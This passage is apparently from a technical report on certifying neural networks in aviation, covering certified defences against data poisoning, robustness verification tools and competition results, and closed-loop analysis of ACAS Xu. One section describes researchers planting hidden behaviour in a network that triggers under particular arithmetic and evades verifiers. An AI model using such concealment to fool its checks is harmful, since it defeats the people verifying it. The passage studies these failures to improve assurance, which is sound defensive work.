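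The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. For the harder pictures in CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version of the method, Finite Aggregation, which uses each example in several models to get stronger guarantees.

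### Bounding every possible set of weights

Developers who want to keep a single model can instead calculate limits on its weights. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, call their method abstract gradient training. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, wide enough to contain any value that a permitted change to the data could produce. At first, both limits equal the starting weight. Training then goes through the data in batches, and for each batch the computer does the following:

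1. It finds the range of outputs that the network could give for each example, with every weight anywhere between its limits.
2. It works backwards from these outputs to the range of each example's gradient, allowing for permitted changes to the example itself.
3. It combines the gradients into a range for their average. If up to n examples may be faulty, it assumes the worst n for each weight.
4. It subtracts the largest possible gradient, times the learning rate, from the lower limit, and the smallest from the upper limit.

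After the last batch, the engineer checks whether the model would give the same answer to a given input for all weights between the limits. If so, no permitted change to the data could have altered that answer.

The one-weight model shows how this works and why the limits become too wide. Its training data has a correct example, x = 2 with label 6, and a doubtful one, x = 1 with a label anywhere from 3 to 5. The weight w starts at 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the first training step, the calculated limits are 2.5 and 2.7, which are exact. After the second, they are 2.65 and 3.15, but the true range is 2.75 to 3.05. For the lower limit, step 4 of the calculation combined the lowest weight with a gradient that only the highest weight could produce. The limits are still safe, but the excess width grows with each training step. After ten training steps, they are almost 23 apart, although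 the weight can vary by less than 0.4.

Sosnin and colleagues often have to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get useful limits. A larger batch dilutes the effect of a fixed number of bad examples. The limits also become looser as networks get deeper or wider.

Their experiments give an idea of the size of network that the method can handle. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units from start to finish to predict household electricity use. For larger networks they bounded only a final stage of fine-tuning:

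- **Retinal scans.** The network had two convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image, followed by a layer of 100 units. They fine-tuned only the later part, adding a disease that the model had not seen before. About 600 of the 3,000 new images in a batch could have wrong labels before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning.
- **Steering.** They took PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from camera images, and fine-tuned its last layers (of 100, 50 and 10 units) on a video with difficult lighting. They could then limit the error in the predicted angle when up to a given number of labels were slightly wrong.

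Abstract gradient training typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training. In a comparison on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, voting gave stronger guarantees in every setting, but it needed 3,000 models. Engineers can, however, apply abstract gradient training to an existing training program.

The method also covers examples that somebody adds, deletes or replaces. A new example could have an enormous gradient, so developers have to cap every gradient at a fixed size during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives separate limits for deletion and replacement. It also describes a way to get tighter limits, but this requires solving NP-hard problems. The guarantees apply only if the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate stay exactly the same.

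### From a prediction to an aircraft

An engineer who can identify a data fault of limited size, such as 500 doubtful labels among 50,000, can now often calculate its effect on a model's predictions, and can sometimes prove that it had no effect. Calling such faults "intractable in practice" is therefore too broad today. That description was easier to defend in 2021, shortly after Basu and colleagues had shown how badly the best-known method performed on deep networks.

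The effects of other faults are harder to calculate. The calculation behind MAGIC can in principle give a derivative for any setting that varies continuously, including the learning rate, although Ilyas and Engstrom tested it only on removed data. The number of layers doesn't vary continuously, so the calculation can't give a derivative for it. If nobody photographed wet runways, there are no images whose influence it could calculate. Somebody also has to suspect a fault before calculating its effect.

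Even an accurate prediction of the training data's influence doesn't provide much of the information a fault tree needs. Suppose an engineer uses MAGIC and finds that the 500 doubtful labels raised the loss on one image of a wet runway from 0.2 to 0.3. The engineer still has to convert this into metres of error over a whole approach and find out how often aircraft land in such conditions, neither of which can be derived from the training data.

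Research on robots comes a little closer to linking training data to safety. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot control program's score in the setting where the robot will work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly uses influence functions to relate a robot's performance to its training examples. A performance score is closer to safety than the loss on an image, but it isn't the probability of a particular accident per hour of operation.

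A guarantee that an answer would not have changed is more useful than a predicted change in the loss. If the 500 labels could not have affected the detector's answer to an image, they could not have affected what the aircraft did in response, and the engineer can stop tracing. With voting, the detector could calculate this margin in flight for each new image. But the guarantee covers only the effect of the altered examples, so the answer may still be wrong. If all 51 models learned from photographs taken on dry days, they could unanimously miss a wet runway.

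## What does robustness mean, and how is it proved?

Voting and bounded weights can guarantee that a few bad training examples did not change a model's answer to an image. Local robustness is a similar guarantee that small changes to the image itself would not change the answer.

### Local and global

Delseny and colleagues call a model locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ closer to x than a distance δ:

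f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < δ

The bars stand for a distance, and δ is the radius. If the model outputs a position, the engineer replaces "the same answer" with "an answer within a set number of metres".

The engineer also has to choose how to measure distance. In the maximum norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel. In the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening all 10,000 pixels of an image by 0.01 moves it by 0.01 in the maximum norm and by 1 in the Euclidean norm.

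The white paper gives no such exact definition of global robustness, the ability to cope with abnormal or unknown inputs. It sometimes extends the term to combinations of disturbances, including changes to design choices and settings. Vidot and colleagues list data shifts, unknown kinds of object and physical attacks as separate problems that are all called robustness.

An engineer can't simply demand local robustness at every input. A model with two possible answers has to switch from one to the other somewhere, and inputs right beside that border are never locally robust. What an engineer can demand everywhere is a limit on how fast the output changes:

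|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant.

### Robust, but is it right?

As the all-zero network showed, a model can be perfectly robust and still give wrong answers.

Generalisation concerns the new inputs a model receives in use, which may be far from any image the engineers have examined. Delseny and colleagues describe how researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of the best models fell by 3–15%. Proofs about inputs close to the old images would not have predicted this drop.

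Training stability is also distinct from robustness, since a recipe that gives a different model with every seed can still produce a robust one. A system can be resilient without robust components. For example, a second camera may keep an aircraft on course after the first fails, even if neither camera's detector is robust.

### Why engineers want a proof

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues found that changing an ordinary picture in ways a person can't see could make a network classify it as an ostrich. Other researchers then proposed defences, but by 2021, according to Delseny and colleagues, new attacks had defeated each published defence within a few weeks.

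A successful attack proves that a model is not robust, but failed attacks do little to show that it is. Suppose an image consists of 150,528 colour values, and each may go up one step, go down one step or stay as it is. The number of possible versions has more than 70,000 digits, so nobody can test them all one by one, but formal verification covers them all at once.

### A proof by interval arithmetic

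Take a miniature runway detector whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are brightness readings from two parts of an image:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The detector returns "yes" when y is positive. At x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1, so the detector returns "yes".

To prove that no change of up to 0.1 in either reading can alter this, the engineer calculates with ranges instead of numbers:

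1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Their sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so h₁ has the same range.
3. Their difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₂.
4. y is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since y is positive throughout, the answer is "yes" for every pair of readings in the range, and proving this for infinitely many pairs took only a few additions.

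For changes of up to 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The difference lies between −0.1 and 1.1, which ReLU turns into 0 to 1.1. The calculated range for y is now −0.2 to 2.1, which includes values for both answers, so it doesn't show whether the detector is robust. In fact, y can only lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so the detector is robust.

The calculated range is too wide, or loose, because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as if they were unrelated. The bound of −0.2 combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.7, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = 1.3. (The limits on the weights in abstract gradient training grew too wide for the same reason.) In this example, interval arithmetic can prove robustness for any radius below 0.25, although the detector is robust for any radius up to 0.5.

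*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, so when it fails to prove a property, the engineer doesn't know whether the model lacks the property or the method couldn't prove it.

### Straight lines and split cases

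A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For changes of up to 0.3, the input to h₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1. Over that range the bent graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

h₂ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

Since h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ here, the engineer can put both into y:

y ≥ (1/12)x₁ + (23/12)x₂ − 11/120

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35, so the detector is robust at this radius. Most of x₁ has cancelled out, which cannot happen when h₁ and h₂ are treated only as separate ranges.

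At a radius of 0.45, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.1 and fails. The engineer can then split the problem at the bend in the ReLU:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

Both cases give "yes", so the proof is complete. No proof exists at a radius of 0.6, because the readings 1.0 and −0.1 give y = −0.2. A verifier would return these readings as a counterexample.

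A certifier can also split the inputs. At a radius of 0.3, halving the range of x₁ and using plain interval arithmetic on each half gives a lower bound of 0.1 for each half. Splitting works well for networks with only a few inputs.

If the method splits cases wherever bounds are too loose, it will eventually settle every question about a ReLU network, so it is complete as well as sound. But each unit that might switch on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

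### From Reluplex to bound propagation

Katz and colleagues published a well-known early verifier, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives every ReLU unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first ignores the connection between them. It then repairs the pairs that break the ReLU rule, one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

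Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. It is this hard because small networks can encode logical puzzles. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 0 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 1 when none of them is. A network with enough of these units can represent a long list of such conditions, and any input that produces a certain output satisfies them all.

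They tried Reluplex on experimental collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. (The white paper lists 300 units per layer, but 300 is the total for each network.) Some questions took seconds to answer, others took days, and some runs never finished.

Most of today's best verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting. The leading one is α,β-CROWN, whose developers describe it in the report of the 2026 competition for such tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It works roughly like this:

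1. It passes straight-line bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor, which can handle many cases in parallel.
2. It adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. In the example with a radius of 0.3, any line from the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU graph. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2.1 for y, while a slope of 1 gives the exact value, 1.6.
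3. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits a unit into two cases and adds the new condition to the calculation for each case.
4. It repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

### How large a network can they handle?

In the competition's main track, thirteen tools faced 3,373 questions about networks with between about a hundred and 138 million adjustable numbers. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

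| Task of the network | Adjustable numbers | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small images, with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
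| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small images, with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Questions about collision avoidance that once took days now take less than two minutes. The aircraft-parts networks come from Collins Aerospace, which also asked about properties other than robustness, such as whether the estimated life stays within an expected range when the sensor readings lie within given limits.

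The overall figure of 94% does not predict results for a runway detector. Almost a third of the questions concerned the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. The people who propose questions also select them, and they often remove those that a simple method can answer.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tools had no trouble with the largest network, but some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are more than a thousand times smaller, yet 77 questions about them remained open, partly because they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. None of the tools proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1.

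Training also affects how hard a model is to verify. One set of questions used six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. When the developers gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, it still ran out of time on 2,994.

Splitting contributes a lot to these results. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the questions. It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

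### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports a proof usually gives the organisers nothing to check. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The people who set these questions had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so this test is bad at exposing false proofs. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers rejected ten of ACT's results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

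Designers hide counterexamples in some questions, and α,β-CROWN got one of these questions wrong. Second place went to vibecheck, which answered 3,108 questions without a rejected result. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A certifier would then need to trust only the checker, which can be far simpler than the verifier.

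### Quicker guarantees for bigger networks

A Lipschitz constant L gives a guarantee without a search. In the miniature detector, the first layer multiplies a Euclidean distance by at most √2, ReLU never increases it, and the last step multiplies it by at most √2, so L is at most 2. Since y = 1 at the chosen input, y stays positive for every input change of Euclidean length less than 1/2, which is the exact limit in this case.

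In larger networks, multiplying the greatest stretch of each layer usually gives an L much larger than necessary, so developers train networks to keep L small. Once they have L, they can check a new input in milliseconds. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that recent work has applied this approach to models with billions of weights.

Randomised smoothing can be used without knowing how the network works inside. The engineer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on them all and takes the most common answer. This resembles the vote among 51 models in the previous section, except that all the votes come from one model.

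Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies with a different answer lie in the direction of the move. The winner's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R.

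Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it by counting. If σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "runway", the engineer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all labeled "runway", the radius grows only to 0.95.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.62 would let one value change by more than half its range. If the change is spread evenly over 150,528 values, each can change by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

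The guarantee relies on an estimate of p, which has a small chance, here up to 0.1%, of being too high because of an unlucky sample. It also applies to the vote, not the original model, so the aircraft would have to run the model many times for each image. Within these limits, it covers every change up to the radius. Testing random changes and counting how often the answer stays the same gives a weaker result, because the sample could miss a few harmful changes.

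### Fog, glare and the choice of radius

The usual distance measures don't match how weather and movement change an image. If a camera turns just enough to shift the image by one pixel, a pixel on the edge of a white runway marking may go from nearly black to nearly white. In the maximum norm that is almost the largest change possible, although a pilot would see no difference. Glare can saturate a small patch of pixels and leave the rest unchanged.

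Fog can be approximated by mixing every pixel value x with a uniform brightness A:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tA

The value of t is 0 in clear air and 1 when only fog is visible. With A = 0.8 and t = 0.3, a dark pixel of 0.1 rises by 0.21, or about 54 steps out of 255. The competition often uses a radius of one to eight steps for image classifiers, so a proof at that radius would not cover even this moderate fog.

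The engineer could instead have the verifier check every value of t in a range. This covers far fewer images than letting each pixel change separately by up to 54 steps. Researchers have done something similar for other disturbances. In one set of competition problems, a second network slants handwritten digits before they reach the network that reads them. Several tools solved all 72 of these problems.

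Another set covers small movements of an indoor camera, and α,β-CROWN answered 99 of 100 questions. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. That turn shifts a camera's aim by about four millimetres at one kilometre. A camera on a landing aircraft moves much more than that.

A larger radius is not always better, because the right answer may change within it. With A = 0.8, the fog formula makes the miniature detector's output y = 1 + 0.6t, which is positive for every t from 0 to 1. A verifier would correctly prove that the detector is robust to any amount of fog. But at t = 1 both readings are 0.8 whatever is in front of the camera, and the detector still reports a runway, although the engineer would want the answer to change.

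Robustness over a larger radius can also reduce accuracy. One of the networks trained to be easy to verify was trained for changes of up to two steps. It classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for eight steps classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5%.

Delseny and colleagues point out that people choose both the distance and the size of the disturbance, and that these choices only approximate what happens in the world. A verifier can't check whether the choices were good. Local proofs also hold only around the inputs the engineer selected. An engineer who has proved robustness at 10,000 test images still has no proof for the next image captured in flight, unless the method is fast enough to run again on board.

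### The model and the program that runs

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round them. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and how many images the computer handles at once.

Szász and colleagues exploited this to hide behaviour from verifiers. They gave a digit-reading network extra units that detect how the computer is adding and then switch the network to wrong answers. One version read 98.11% of the digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another failed on a graphics processor when given one image at a time but worked when given ten. None of the verifiers they tested caught all of the hidden behaviour.

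This was deliberate sabotage, and rounding seems to do much less harm in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray searched for errors in the results of a certifier that had been formally verified, but only for real-number arithmetic. In three normally trained networks, the search found false guarantees only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none at the radii people use.

Murray then added a very large number to each unit in the last hidden layer of a digit reader and subtracted its effect in the output. With exact arithmetic, this would have changed almost nothing. With rounding, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, which an engineer checking accuracy alone would hardly notice, but 24 of the 9,549 guarantees for test images were now false. A similar alteration to a network trained on CIFAR-10 made 370 guarantees (7.9%) false.

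Developers often make bigger changes when they prepare a model for a small onboard computer, for example by replacing its 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. *ProCerDCL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated conversion of this kind changed the answer for 2 of 400 undisturbed inputs. Engineers can verify the converted model instead of the original. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), verifying a converted model is still an NP problem for the usual kinds of property, so in theory it need not be much harder. Another way to keep the proof and the program consistent, described in *TorchLean* (2026), is to define the network once in the proof language Lean and use that definition for both.

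Aircraft engineers call the general problem semantics preservation. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose solving it with a margin. Suppose the model's error must not exceed 1.0 and the trained model's largest error in testing is 0.55. The onboard version then meets the limit on the same tests if its outputs differ from the trained model's by no more than 0.45. Engineers can therefore check the trained model's error separately from the onboard version's deviation, and the two versions don't have to match exactly.

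Valot and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus Helicopters, tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Their strictest requirement allowed a difference of up to 0.008. On an embedded processor, the largest difference over 4,288 test samples was 0.0000007. Simulated versions with 16-bit and 14-bit integers also passed, but the 12-bit and 10-bit versions failed.

A margin can extend a robustness proof to the onboard program in the same way. The miniature detector's output is at least 0.4 for all changes of up to 0.3. If the onboard program never differs from the model by more than 0.01, its output is at least 0.39 and the answer is still "yes". This limit must hold for every input within the radius, but Valot and colleagues measured the difference only on test samples and leave a proof for future work. Murray's certifier calculates a limit on the rounding error that holds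 for every input within the radius, though only for fairly simple networks. It rejected all the guarantees that the earlier search had shown to be false, and took only milliseconds per input.

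## Do proven properties make a system safe?

A robustness proof covers only one component, even if it holds for the program on board. Delseny and colleagues concentrated on learned components and discussed the surrounding system only under the topic of resilience, so they said little about how to get from a proven property to a safe aircraft.

Robustness alone isn't enough, because an all-zero network gives the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. An engineer could rule out such a network by also requiring different outputs for two particular inputs, and could then add more properties. Researchers have tried a longer list of this kind on a collision-avoidance system.

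### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). It selects the advisory from the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory.

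The designers described an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. Instead of writing a rule for each situation by hand, they had a computer work out which advisories would best reduce the risk of collision without too many unnecessary alerts. The answers fill a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes in its raw form, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). A version with about 180 times fewer entries still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory.

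Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to equal altitude. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

### Ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks with their verifier. Later work sometimes describes all ten as proved, but they proved only six on every network they tested:

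| | Property, in simplified form | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: a turn | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: a turn | 42 | 42 proofs |
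| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Time-out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proof |
| 10 | Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof |

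The 35 failures on property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the researchers had written a requirement that the system didn't need. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real mistake, since the network's advisory differed from the table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

Property 3 covers very few situations, although it sounds central to collision avoidance. It applies when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. At that speed they close those 300 feet in less than a sixth of a second, but the system issues an advisory only once a second. They would meet within a second, and by then even a strong turn would have moved the turning aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The proof is correct, but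 if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn comes too late to keep them safely apart.

A set of networks that always advised "clear of conflict" could satisfy properties 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 and would be perfectly robust, even though it would never advise a turn to avoid a collision. Properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 rule it out, but each requires a turn in only a small set of situations.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one network. The network was robust at three of them at the largest radius they tried, but a small change to either of the other two could alter the advisory. They left to future work whether an aircraft that followed the advisories would avoid a collision.

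### Following the advisories

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied that question for the same family of 45 networks. They analysed the system in closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next input to the networks.

Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. A bad sensor or a slow pilot therefore cannot cause a near collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

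Bak and Tran searched backwards from the near collisions:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the altitude gap had been closing.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded each of those earlier situations to a grid and ran the networks on it, keeping the situation only if the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the group.
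4. They repeated this, second by second. If no situations remained, the system could not reach that group. If they got back to a situation in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, they had found a complete encounter, because the system only becomes active within that distance.

The search found its first unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Because the search rounds the inputs, Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks and exact inputs. The replays also ended in near collisions.

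In one encounter, an aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second, with an intruder far behind it flying at 1,100 feet per second. If both kept their courses, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. But the system advises a right turn, and over 54 seconds the aircraft turns almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path, so that the two end up 254 feet apart.

In another encounter, the aircraft started on dangerous courses that would have brought them just under 500 feet apart. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but after 56 seconds of turning they were 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

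In a third case, lasting 159 seconds, the advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the near collision. The intruder had just passed directly behind the aircraft, where the number for its direction changes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A proof of local robustness on either side of this change would not have revealed the problem, because such a proof only compares inputs that are numerically close.

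Random simulation would have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, each batch as many as developers had used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches contained an average of 17 unsafe encounters. When the altitude gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

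### Were the tables any safer?

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results don't establish whether the table that the networks imitate was safe. The range limit may have come from the table, since Bak and Tran took it from the ranges used in training. The jump at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the compression. Christensen and colleagues note that ordinary networks represent such jumps badly, and suggest describing each angle by its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

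The table's designers aimed to keep average risk low with few unnecessary alerts, not to prevent every near collision. By that measure, a system can be a clear improvement even if it occasionally causes a near collision. All of these results concern an early prototype, and the aviation industry published its standard for ACAS Xu only in 2020.

### Why the proofs did not help

Write s for the situation at one moment, N for the networks and F for the movement of the aircraft over the next second. An encounter then follows the rule

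sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, N(sₜ))

Each of the ten properties restricts N(s) for some set of situations, but safety depends on where the whole sequence of advisories leads. In the encounter where the system turned the aircraft into danger, it issued 54 turn advisories in a row. These could all satisfy the ten properties, because no property forbids a turn that gradually brings the aircraft back into an intruder's path. To write such a property, an engineer would have to calculate where the turns lead, which means analysing the closed loop.

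The same component can also be safe in one aircraft and unsafe in another. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version of the system avoids every near collision if its own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, where they found an unsafe encounter for the original networks. Moving the networks unchanged from a very fast drone to a slow one would therefore preserve every property of the component but not the proof of safety.

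Bak and Tran think that rounding the inputs in the real system could help with certification. The networks would then behave like a large, finite table, and the backward search would work whatever the networks' size or design. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

### Storing every mistake

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), avoid the question of which properties to prove by comparing the networks with the whole table. They train the networks on every entry, then run them on the same entries and store the correct advisory wherever the networks get it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry. If that entry has a stored advisory, the system issues it, and otherwise it uses the network. They call this combination a safety net.

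They tried it on two simplified public systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs:

| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

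Both would fit into current aircraft computers. A less accurate network would need a longer list of corrections, but the combined system would match the table just as completely. Developers also don't have to worry about overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, because here the aim is to memorise the examples and there are no new ones.

The guarantee covers only the table's entries. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's direction, about 9 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that shifts its calculated position sideways by nearly 1,600 feet. The original table-based systems blend neighbouring entries instead of choosing the nearest, so between entries the safety net may give different advice from theirs.

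Damour and colleagues, who included several members of the French working group, had handled this differently when they introduced safety nets in 2021. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's entries. However, their work covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with one fixed speed for each.

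A safety net also reproduces any danger in the table. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it excludes the slow aircraft and fast intruders that appear in many of Bak and Tran's unsafe encounters. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in their horizontal system, so a safety net for the full system would be much larger.

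Above all, the method requires the right answer for every possible input. Designers have a table of these answers for collision avoidance, but nobody can write one for every possible image of a runway.

### A camera in the loop

Engineers can still analyse a closed loop that includes a camera if they replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

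They sorted the network's estimates into five positions and three headings, and compared them with the truth on 11,108 images. The network got the position right in 62% of the images and the heading right in 70%. For example, when the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network estimated its heading as straight 67.5% of the time, left 30.4% and right 2.1%. They combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculated how likely the aircraft was to break either limit. The size of this calculation depends on the number of categories, not the size of the network, and 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

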